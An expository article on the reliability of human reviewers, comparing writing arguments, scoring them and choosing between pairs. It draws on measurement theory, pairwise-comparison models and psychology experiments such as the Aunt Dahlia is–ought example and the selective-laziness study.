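# Judging Between Arguments and Writing Them: How Reliable Are Human Reviewers?

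## Writing an argument, scoring it, and choosing between two

Examiners mark essays, referees review scientific papers, and annotators (people who label or score texts, usually for pay) grade the answers of AI systems. All of them judge reasoning they did not produce. An organisation that wants human judgement on a hard question can ask a person to write an argument, score an existing one, or choose the better of two. Researchers in measurement theory, psychology, computational linguistics and AI have studied how far to trust the results of each method.

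### One argument, three tasks

A short philosophical argument shows how the tasks differ. It comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of positions and critiques with expert scores. Its target is the is–ought gap, the thesis that no claim about what someone ought to do follows from statements of fact alone. In paraphrase, it runs:

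1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first line reports a belief, and the second looks like a fact about how good Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are. If the argument works, it derives a moral conclusion from premises that seem factual.

In *unaided writing*, the reviewer gets only the argument and has to explain what is wrong with it, if anything. A reviewer can easily sense a trick and still be unable to say where it is.

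In *single-item rating*, the reviewer gets the argument with one reply and scores the reply, in this collection from 0 to 1. One reply objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and anyone can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. Three expert raters gave the reply overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave it 0.9.

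*Pairwise comparison.* The reviewer sees that reply next to another one, which identifies the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral beliefs, means saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The three experts scored this reply 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer only has to say which reply is better, without scoring either. When the rules forbid a tie, the task is a forced choice.

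Aunt Dahlia is an easy case for the raters. But four raters in the same project gave a critique of a proposal to impose ethnic quotas on residential districts overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

### Two claims that people run together

The first claim is that judging an argument is easier than writing one, so someone who could never have come up with the reply about the second premise may still recognise it as good. The second claim is that comparing arguments is a more reliable way to judge them than scoring them, so the same person will go wrong less often when choosing between the two replies than when placing either of them on a scale.

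The claim that judging is easier than writing is easy to confuse with the claim that comparing two items is easier than scoring one, because comparing is itself a kind of judging. Most of the evidence that people cite concerns only the second claim. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts who judged paintings agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they scored one picture at a time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction for eight people judging image captions. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), which studies conversations with chatbots, asserts that picking the better of two is easier than giving an absolute score. Nobody in these studies had to paint a picture, write a caption or write a chatbot's replies, so the results could all be correct even if judging were no easier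 than writing.

Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, either. If an experiment found that people reliably recognise sound refutations they cannot write, that would support the first claim but leave open whether they should score those refutations or rank them.

Cooper and Oesterheld's project rests on the related thesis that, in philosophy, people can evaluate arguments with less disagreement than they can evaluate conclusions. Two reviewers may disagree about whether utilitarianism is true but agree that a particular objection to it is serious. The thesis is plausible, but it compares judging arguments with judging conclusions, so someone could accept it and still doubt both of the claims above.

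"Easier" also needs defining, since it can mean quicker, less tiring, or more often right. A reviewer may choose between two replies in seconds and choose badly, so saving time supports neither claim unless the judgements remain as good.

### Agreement, stability and validity

Reliability has more than one meaning too. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished reproducibility, stability and accuracy, a scheme that *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out together with the test for each. In slightly different words:

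- *Agreement* is how often, or how closely, different reviewers give the same judgement of the same item. To measure it, several people judge the same items independently.
- *Stability* is how well one reviewer repeats their own judgement. To measure it, the same person judges the same items again after a delay.
- *Validity* is how well a judgement tracks the thing it should measure, such as whether an argument's conclusion is correct. To measure it, someone has to have a standard to check against.

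Researchers who work with language data routinely report how often annotators agree with each other, but almost never how often each annotator gives the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that measured this consistency. They then had sixteen online workers label 50 items in each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and repeat the work two weeks later. On average, workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time, while agreement between different workers was 66.7%. A good part of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so both figures would presumably be higher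 for ordinary items.

High stability doesn't imply agreement between annotators. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that the sole annotator of a medieval Latin corpus made the same grammatical decision on recurring phrases more than 99% of the time across rounds weeks or months apart. The paper notes that this figure doesn't show that a second person would have applied the scheme the same way, and that consistency is easiest on formulaic, repeated phrases.

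Some parts of a judgement can also be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's function, then did the same again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments' functions differently. One reader and three myths are very limited evidence, but a reviewer of arguments could plausibly show the same pattern, finding the same weak step on each reading but changing their mind about how much it matters.

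Agreement is necessary for validity in one limited sense, which is that if two reviewers give opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong or the question is a bad one. But agreement doesn't guarantee validity. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. If three hurried reviewers saw the word "ought" in the first premise about Aunt Dahlia and all scored the bad reply 0.9, as the model did, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong.

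This worry applies even to the experts' near-unanimous praise for the good reply. That reply begins by granting that the argument is logically valid, and all three raters gave it the full 1.00 for correctness. In the abstract of a conference talk, the philosopher Charles Pigden (2026) argues that the validity of a derivation of the same form depends on the theory of truth one adopts. On one theory, the derivation is valid, but its premises already use an "ought". On another, it is valid only with an added premise, which also contains an "ought". Pigden thinks the is–ought gap survives either way, so the reply's main point is probably safe. But its opening concession may be wrong, and the raters' agreement can't settle whether it is.

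When questions have right answers, researchers can measure agreement and validity separately and compare them. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, showed people pairs of written justifications for answers to reasoning problems and asked which answer was better justified. Novice raters agreed with one another on about 71% of choices and picked the justification behind the more accurate answer 62% of the time. For experts, the figures were 81% and 74%. On one probability problem, however, experts picked the more accurate side only 44% of the time, which is below chance. The paper gives no agreement figure for that problem alone, so we can't tell whether the experts made the same mistake or disagreed with one another.

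### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw percentages of agreement mislead, because two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. The usual correction is:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The numerator is the agreement beyond what guessing would give, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond guessing. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

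In an invented example, two reviewers read 100 critiques and decide whether each one refutes its target. The first says yes to 20 and the second to 10. They both say yes to 6 and both say no to 76, so they agree on 82 out of 100. If each had given the same number of yeses at random, they would both have said yes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and both no with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Chance agreement is therefore 0.74, and agreement corrected for chance is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. Much of the reviewers' raw agreement comes from both saying no to most critiques, because most are bad and both reviewers know it.

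Suppose the same two reviewers now make 100 forced choices between a left-hand and a right-hand critique, and each chooses left half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5. If they again agree on 82, the corrected value is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64, double the earlier value even though the raw agreement is the same. So comparing scoring with forced choice by raw percentages may measure little more than the number of options and how often reviewers use each. If chance agreement is 0.5, the corrected agreement in Marcoci's study is about 0.41 for novices and 0.62 for experts.

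Artstein and Poesio compare three versions of the formula, which differ in how they estimate chance agreement. The first assumes that reviewers choosing at random would use every category equally often. The second uses the rate at which the two reviewers combined chose each category, and the third, Cohen's kappa, which is the version in the invented case, uses each reviewer's own rates. In their example, where two people agree on 70 out of 100 items, the three versions give 0.40, 0.34 and 0.35, respectively.

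None of these measures suits a graded scale very well, since they would count 0.95 and 1.00 as plain disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, lets a researcher count small disagreements less than large ones. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how similar two AI responses were. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When the same people saw some pairs again, no rating moved by more than one point. The reviewers seem to have been individually consistent but to have applied different standards, although staying within one point on a five-point scale is a much looser test than alpha, and the two results aren't directly comparable.

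### How to measure the writing

Writing has no agreement score of its own. If two philosophers respond to the Aunt Dahlia argument, one may attack the second premise while the other, following Pigden, questions the logic. Both responses might be good, so it would be a mistake to count the difference between them as unreliability. An experimenter who wants to compare writing with judging must first convert the writing into something on which agreement can be measured.

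One way to measure writing is to use questions with right answers and check whether the writer reached them. In Marcoci's study, the teams that wrote the justifications gave answers with an average accuracy of 0.61, and the novices who later judged those justifications chose the more accurate side 62% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of all forced choices right but almost never solves an open problem. The teams also had 48 hours, while the novices took a median of about nine seconds per choice, and the 62% excludes pairs whose answers were equally accurate. A fair test would have the same people write and judge on the same questions and would allow for guessing in each task.

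The other way to score the writing is to have people rate it afterwards, which is the only option when a question has no right answer. The raters' faults then affect the writer's score. If someone submits the bad reply about the first premise and careless raters like it, that person will be scored as a capable writer. Measuring writing this way assumes that judging works, which is half of what the experiment is meant to test. Using independent raters who agree closely and have plenty of time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

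### Reviewing the work of AI systems

Developers need reviewers who can judge answers they could not have written themselves, and do so in less time than writing would take. The clearest example is preference training, where people choose between a model's outputs and their choices help shape the next version. If judging is no easier than writing, a reviewer weaker than the model can contribute little, whether by scoring answers or comparing them. If judging is easier but comparing has no advantage over scoring, the developer can choose whichever is cheaper.

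For a program or a numerical problem, tests or a known solution can often replace the reviewer. Cooper and colleagues study questions where nothing can, such as whether humans have free will or whether GPT-5 is conscious. They call these questions conceptual, meaning that there is no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. A developer can measure agreement and stability on such questions without an answer key. Measuring validity requires an answer key or some substitute for it, and the Aunt Dahlia scores show that matching scores are a poor substitute.

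## Why judging may be easier than writing, and comparing easier than scoring

A writer has to find a good argument, while a judge only has to recognise one. In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021 takes most people several minutes, but anyone can quickly check that 43 × 47 works. In the Aunt Dahlia case, the writer has to think to look for an "ought" in the second premise, while the judge reads a reply that points to it.

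Arguments are harder to check than multiplications, though, because no procedure settles whether an argument is good. To trust one, a judge needs some confidence that it has no serious flaw. That means thinking of objections, which is also part of writing an argument. A judge who can't work out why the bad reply about the first premise fails may well accept it. How much of the writer's work a judge has to do probably depends on how easy the flaws are to spot. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning gives a separate, psychological reason to expect judges to do well. It holds that people examine other people's arguments more critically than their own.

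### What a judge can add

Suppose two people independently write replies to the same argument, and each reply is good with probability 0.4. Both replies are good with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and both are bad with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the remaining 0.48 of cases, one is good and the other bad. If a judge picks the good reply from a mixed pair 75% of the time, the chosen reply is good with probability

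0.16 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.52

The judge has raised the chance of a good reply from 0.40 to 0.52 without writing anything. All of the gain comes from the mixed pairs, in which only one reply is good. A judge who guesses stays at 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.40. Even a perfect judge reaches only 0.64, because 36% of pairs contain no good reply.

In general, if each draft is good with probability p, and the judge picks the good draft from a pair of one good and one bad with probability q, the chosen draft is good with probability p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1). The gain is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks when nearly all drafts are good or nearly all are bad. On a hard question where only one draft in twenty is good, a judge with q = 0.75 raises the chance of choosing a good one from 0.05 to about 0.07.

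Marcoci and colleagues' judges weren't choosing between good and bad replies, but their accuracy rates give a rough idea of realistic values for q. A judge with the experts' 74% accuracy would do about as well as the one in the example. With the novices' 62%, the chance of choosing a good reply would rise only from 0.40 to 0.46, and with the experts' 44% on the probability problem, it would fall to 0.37.

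More drafts help too. If the same judge runs a knockout tournament, the winner is good with probability 0.64 with four drafts and 0.76 with eight. These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that the judge stays 75% accurate in every round, and the bad drafts that survive the first round will tend to be the ones that fool this judge. They also assume that the writers make independent mistakes. If the writers share a misconception, fewer pairs will contain one good draft and one bad one, so the judge will have fewer chances to choose a good draft over a bad one.

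None of this shows that judging is easier than writing. The judge only has to beat chance on mixed pairs, and someone could do that while finding both tasks hard. A reviewer who writes good replies 60% of the time would also do better to write one than to choose between these two drafts with 75% accuracy. So to decide which task to give a reviewer, an organisation needs to know how good the reviewer is at each task and how good the available drafts are.

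### Why it helps when one person sees both items

The case for comparing over scoring starts from a simple model of a score:

score = quality + rater offset + noise

The rater offset is a reviewer's steady tendency to score higher or lower than others, and the noise is whatever varies from one scoring to the next. Suppose Ann scores critique A and Ben scores critique B. Subtracting Ben's score from Ann's gives

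(quality of A − quality of B) + (Ann's offset − Ben's offset) + (noise in A's score − noise in B's score)

If Ann scores both critiques, her offset appears in both scores and cancels when the scores are compared, so only the noise can make her rank them wrongly.

Suppose critique A is better than critique B by 1 point, and raters' offsets and noise vary independently, each following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a different rater scores each critique, the difference between the scores contains two offsets and two noise terms, so its variance is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. The true gap is half a standard deviation, and the scores put the critiques in the right order about 69% of the time. If one rater scores both, the offset cancels. The variance is then 2 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the order is right about 76% of the time. If the offsets' standard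 deviation were 2, two raters would be right 62% of the time and one rater still 76%.

The improvement comes from having one person see both items. It occurs whether Ann says which critique is better or scores each one and lets someone else subtract. If an experiment finds pairwise comparisons more reliable than scores from different people, the reason may only be that the same person judged both items. To show that the comparison itself helps, the experiment has to test whether Ann's choices are more reliable than the order of her own scores.

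Reviewers' scales can differ by more than a constant. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers where the first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. Subtracting a constant from one reviewer's scores can't correct for this. But each reviewer's ordering is unaffected by such differences, as long as the reviewer gives better items higher scores. Many researchers have concluded that, without assumptions about how reviewers' scales differ, the ordering is the only useful information in the scores.

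Wang and Shah prove that this is wrong. Say a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviews one paper, assigned at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the worse paper scores 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, it scores 0.7 and the better paper scores 0.3. Always picking the higher-scoring paper is therefore no better than tossing a coin. But the gap is larger when the better paper scores higher, and Wang and Shah use this. Their rule is to pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap. One of the formulas they suggest would be right about 54% of the time here, and they show that the rule beats a coin toss for any pair of scales.

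That gain is small, and it is relative to having no comparison at all. In the basic version of Wang and Shah's model, which has no noise, one reviewer who saw both papers would order them correctly every time. Wang and Shah also restrict their argument to careful work such as peer review. For quick online tasks, they accept that people's scores may contradict their rankings, and that ranking is often easier and faster.

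### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained how to turn choices into measurements. His examples include handwriting specimens and children's drawings, for which no physical unit of excellence exists. He reasoned that how good a specimen seems to an observer fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at the time. If two specimens are far apart in quality, the fluctuations rarely reverse their order. If they are close, reversals are common. The proportion of choices going each way therefore indicates how far apart the specimens are:

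S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations in the same judgement. x₁₂ is the proportion of choices for specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1.

The simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, assumes that r is zero and that all the fluctuations have the same size, which serves as the unit of measurement. The formula then becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂. If a reviewer prefers critique A to critique B 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the gap is 1. This reverses the calculation for one rater by working from the rate of choices to the gap in quality.

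Thurstone gave two reasons why r might differ from zero. An observer in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, which makes r positive and acts like a shared offset. An unusually fine specimen can also make the other look worse, which makes r negative.

Thurstone meant his law of comparative judgment for one observer who judges each pair many times. Applying it to a group whose members judge each pair once also requires assuming that the quality people perceive in a specimen follows a normal curve across the group. He thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of the specimen. A panel of committed utilitarians and Kantians judging arguments about utilitarianism might be split in that way.

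The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, apply it to arguments in this form:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose reviewers compare three critiques, A, B and C, making 30 choices for each pair. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds and 4/(4 + 1) is four fifths. Real results rarely fit exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Without the comparisons of A with C, the other two results would still give the same strengths and predict that A beats C 80% of the time.

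The logarithms of the strengths correspond to Thurstone's scale positions. If w is the logarithm of a critique's strength, the probability that critique A beats critique B is 1/(1 + e^−(w_A − w_B)), so it depends only on the difference between w_A and w_B. The main difference from Case V is that the curve is logistic instead of normal.

In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described his unit of measurement as "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method includes checks of internal consistency. If A beat C only 55% of the time instead of the predicted 80%, a single scale would describe the reviewers' choices badly. Passing the check doesn't establish validity, because reviewers who favoured longer critiques, and favoured them more strongly the greater the difference in length, could produce choices that fit the model very well.

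### What pairwise designs cost

Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, or 45 for 10 items and 4,950 for 100. For each judgement, the reviewer must consider two texts. Marcoci and colleagues list the number and monotony of these judgements among the method's drawbacks.

Few large projects compare every pair. The collection that Ocampo and colleagues use has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Comparing every pair within each topic would take roughly 40,000 comparisons, but the annotators made 13,952. Only one annotator judged each pair, which saved money but made it impossible to measure how often two annotators would have agreed. Sorting methods can also reduce the number of comparisons by inferring some results from others.

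The accuracy of estimates from comparisons depends on which pairs the reviewers see. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) calculate how a design's worst-case error grows with the number of items when the number of judgements is fixed. If reviewers compare every pair, or compare every item with one common reference item, the squared error grows with the square of the number of items. If they compare each item only with the next one in a chain, it grows at least as fast as the cube, because errors build up along the chain. A design with only a single comparison linking two groups of items does just as badly, and without any link nobody can put the groups on one scale. When online workers judged circle areas, people's ages and distances between cities, comparing every pair gave the best results and the chain gave the worst.

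Comparisons also rank critiques without measuring how good each one is. If every critique in a set improved by the same amount, reviewers' choices would stay the same. The top critique may still fail to refute its target, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to decide whether an argument is good enough to use. To address this, an organiser can add a few critiques of known quality to the set, or ask reviewers for ratings as well.

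Another cost is that the reviewer has to squeeze several qualities into one verdict. Marcoci and colleagues cite earlier research that found 15 different categories relevant to the quality of reasoning. Collapsing even three of them can produce choices that go round in a circle. Suppose a reviewer sees three critiques with these merits, where 3 is best:

| Critique | Correctness | Importance | Clarity |
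|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the reviewer always prefers the critique that is better on more qualities, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. Each choice is reasonable, but no ranking fits all three. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out how much order various models assume. Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model make some of the strongest assumptions, and both rule out such cycles. If each pair were compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model would give all three critiques the same strength, and the result would look as if reviewers had no clear preferences.

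In the collection that Ocampo and colleagues use, annotators compared arguments separately on logic, persuasiveness and how well they help to resolve a disagreement. This partly avoids combining different qualities into one judgement, but it triples the number of judgements.

### When comparing beats scoring

The argument that scoring can never be worse than comparing assumes that people make the same errors in both tasks, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, an earlier version of the 2015 paper. The argument is that you can put scores in order, but you can't work out scores from a single choice, so scores must contain at least as much information. The researchers tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each task. They randomly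 assigned each worker to give numbers or make pairwise choices, then turned each scoring worker's numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers.

The results in the 2015 version were:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
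| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

For search results and taglines, which have no right answers, "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing produced less error than scoring on six of the seven tasks, though the difference was sometimes small. It was also faster on all seven, but workers who compared gave one answer per pair, while those who scored gave a number for every item.

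Rater offset can't explain why the direct choices were more accurate, because the researchers compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. Rastogi and colleagues later developed a statistical test for this and found that people's direct comparisons do follow a different pattern from comparisons derived from their ratings, though the test doesn't show which method is more accurate.

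None of the seven tasks involved judging an argument. The closest may be the tagline task, where workers had to judge originality, clarity and relevance together. This was the one task where comparing did slightly worse than scoring. That result is fragile, since the 2014 version reports the opposite order, with 29% disagreement for comparing taglines and 31% for scoring them.

Lower error on each judgement doesn't guarantee better final estimates, because a choice between two items gives less detail than a score. Shah and colleagues compared the two formats using Thurstone's model for choices and a model in which each score is the item's quality plus noise. For each model, they worked out the smallest worst-case error any estimation method could achieve. This error depends in the same way on the number of items and judgements in both models, so the better format depends only on how noisy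 each kind of judgement is and how widely the items differ in quality.

The researchers could not say exactly how much less noisy comparing has to be for it to be better than scoring. With the constants in the 2014 version, even under the most favourable conditions, comparing is certain to be better only if the variance of the noise in scores is more than 80 times that of the noise in comparisons. Scoring is certain to be better only if that ratio is below 0.0002. Most real tasks surely lie between these limits, where the theory does not determine which method is better. The scoring model also leaves out rater offsets, so anyone applying it to scores from different people has to count the offsets as additional noise.

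Their experiments are more informative. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. Comparing gave smaller errors than scoring for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two methods nearly tied on spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparing also ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks. The advantage for distances should be treated with caution. The rank correlation between the true order and the order from scores was only 0.085, which corresponds to about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. That matches the 46% raw error for scoring distances in the 2014 version, but it seems inconsistent with the revised figure of 20%.

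Shah and colleagues advise organisers to choose a format after measuring the noise in each on a few items with known answers. Nobody has such items for conceptual questions. An organiser could use reasoning problems with known solutions instead, but would have to assume that reviewers make similar errors on conceptual questions.

### Seeing items side by side

Christopher Hsee's 1996 evaluability hypothesis gives a reason to doubt an assumption in all these models, that an item has the same underlying quality for a reviewer whether it stands alone or next to another item. The hypothesis is that some attributes mean little to people until they have something to compare them with. In his best-known example, people who saw one dictionary at a time offered more money for a pristine one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for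 the larger dictionary. Few people know how many entries a dictionary should have, so the entry counts were hard to judge without a comparison.

Arguments have attributes like this. A reviewer who reads a single critique may find it hard to tell whether it has missed a much stronger objection. The bad reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument can look convincing on its own, and seeing it next to the reply about the second premise may alert the reviewer to the mistake. If so, comparing has the benefit of giving the reviewer information that scoring one item doesn't, in addition to cancelling offsets. An organiser could get much of this benefit by showing the reviewer both replies and asking for a score for each.

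Hsee and Jiaying Zhang described an opposite danger in 2004, which they called distinction bias. People who view options side by side tend to overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to someone who experiences only one. A shopper might pay a lot more for a television because its picture is slightly sharper than the next set's, and never notice the extra sharpness at home. A reviewer might likewise prefer the slightly more polished of two critiques, even though either would seem polished enough to someone who read it alone.

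When a reviewer must choose between two items, exaggerating a relevant difference does no harm if all the other differences favor the same item, because the reviewer still picks the better one. But if seeing the items side by side makes a small, obvious difference in style outweigh a larger, less visible difference in reasoning, the reviewer picks the wrong one, and if most reviewers notice the same difference, they will agree on the wrong choice. Thurstone conjectured that such contrast effects would be slight for complex material like handwriting, where an observer has many attributes to attend to, but he left this for experiments to test.

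## Experiments on producing arguments and evaluating other people's

The argumentative theory of reasoning, which Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), is the main psychological case for thinking that people judge arguments better than they produce them. It starts from the idea that communication survives only if speakers and listeners both gain from it. Listeners gain from true information, but speakers may mislead them, so listeners need to consider how far to trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still convince them by offering premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and assessing arguments of this kind, and that its benefits to someone thinking alone are secondary.

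The theory makes different predictions for speakers and listeners. It predicts that a speaker who wants to persuade will look for arguments on one side only, which psychologists call myside or confirmation bias, and will stop at the first passable one. *Argumentation and human reason* (Mercier, 2019), a workshop talk, gives the example of Sylvia, who wants Helen to come to a Japanese restaurant. Sylvia could try to guess every objection, such as the price or the raw fish, but it takes less effort to say that the restaurant is good and wait to hear what Helen objects to. Helen, as the listener, has to be more careful, because she loses out if she accepts a bad argument or rejects a good one.

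Mercier and Sperber expect people to be lazy when they defend their own view and nobody challenges them, but quite good at attacking someone else's. They cite an experiment in which mock jurors reached a verdict and then saw an alternative one, and nearly all of them could find arguments against it. A reviewer who writes a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is also attacking someone else's view, so the theory gives little reason to expect laziness there. The theory supports the claim that judging is easier than writing mainly when writers are defending their own answers.

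### People who judged their own arguments without knowing it

It is hard to compare how people treat their own arguments and other people's, because the arguments differ in quality. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people evaluate their own arguments, presented as someone else's.

They recruited 237 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them five short reasoning problems, each with an unstated premise. In an example from Mercier's talk, a shop sells apples among other products, and none of the apples are organic. What follows about the fruit in the shop? The valid answer is that some fruits are not organic, since apples are fruits. A tempting wrong answer is that nobody can tell. The experiment went as follows:

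1. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an explanation.
2. They then saw all five problems again. Each time, the screen reminded them of their own answer and showed a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer.
3. On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. Participants who had answered wrongly read that they had given the valid answer, and participants who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. The "other participant's" answer and argument were really their own.
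4. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

The analysis left out everyone who said yes and a few people who had switched to a third answer. A second experiment with 174 new participants added an opening stage in which people gave a fast, intuitive answer before writing any explanation.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 237 | 174 |
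| Said they noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| Removed for choosing a third answer | 3 | 8 |
| Left in the analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported an invalid answer | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when it supported the valid answer | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Valid answers before evaluating | 41% | 43% |
| Valid answers after evaluating | 62% | 64% |

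More than half of the deceived participants rejected an argument they had written a few minutes earlier. In both experiments, they were about 25 percentage points more likely to reject their argument when it was bad than when it was good.

The second experiment shows how little people examined their arguments while writing them. Across all participants, 17% of those whose intuitive answer was wrong changed it when they had to explain it, as did 13% of those whose answer was right, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the deceived participants, accuracy fell from 53% to 43% while they wrote. The percentages imply that 11 of the 46 who started out right abandoned their answer, and only 2 of the 40 who started out wrong found the right one. These results also answer the objection that people improve simply by seeing a problem twice, because the writing stage was their second look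 and it didn't help.

### How much of the improvement comes from judging

Only about half of the rise of roughly 20 points in the first experiment comes from people telling good arguments from bad ones. The other half comes from the false reminder. People who had been wrong read that they had given the valid answer, so they could end up right just by keeping it. If everyone had ignored the argument and kept the answer on the screen, 64 of the 108 participants (59%) would have finished with the valid answer, and real participants did only slightly better. If they had rejected 56% of the arguments at random, 51% would have finished with the valid answer. Random rejection would also have given 51% in the second experiment, where the actual figure was 13 points higher because of participants' judgement.

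The 25-point difference in rejection rates is better evidence, since random or uniform rejection couldn't produce it. But participants could see two answers as well as one argument, so they may have judged the answers rather than the argument. Someone who read that they had answered "some fruits are not organic" may have recognised this as correct and kept it without finding any flaw in the argument for the other answer.

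Excluding participants who said they noticed the trick left a group that was weaker at this problem than the whole sample. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they noticed, against 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. Many of those who claimed to have noticed may not have, since only about a third of them in the first experiment could say which problem the researchers had altered. Trouche and colleagues excluded them all so that everyone who remained had been fooled. This was sensible, but it may have raised the rejection rate if people who found the argument familiar or convincing were more likely to spot the trick.

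The second experiment repeated the main result on a new sample, although the same team ran it and used the same five problems.

### Authorship or disagreement?

Participants agreed with the conclusion when they wrote their arguments, but when they evaluated the same arguments, they thought that someone else had written them and that they themselves disagreed with the conclusion. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't show which made people stricter.

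Trouche and colleagues suspect that people are less critical of any argument whose conclusion they accept, whoever wrote it. They cite a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and others on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People who agreed with a conclusion were more likely to call the argument valid, and they were also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. To separate the effects of disagreement and authorship, an experimenter could show people their own arguments as someone else's without changing the answer on the screen. If people still judged those arguments more strictly, authorship would matter independently of disagreement.

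If disagreement is the cause, a reviewer who already accepts an argument's conclusion may be nearly as lax as its author, and a second reviewer will help only if they are inclined to doubt the argument.

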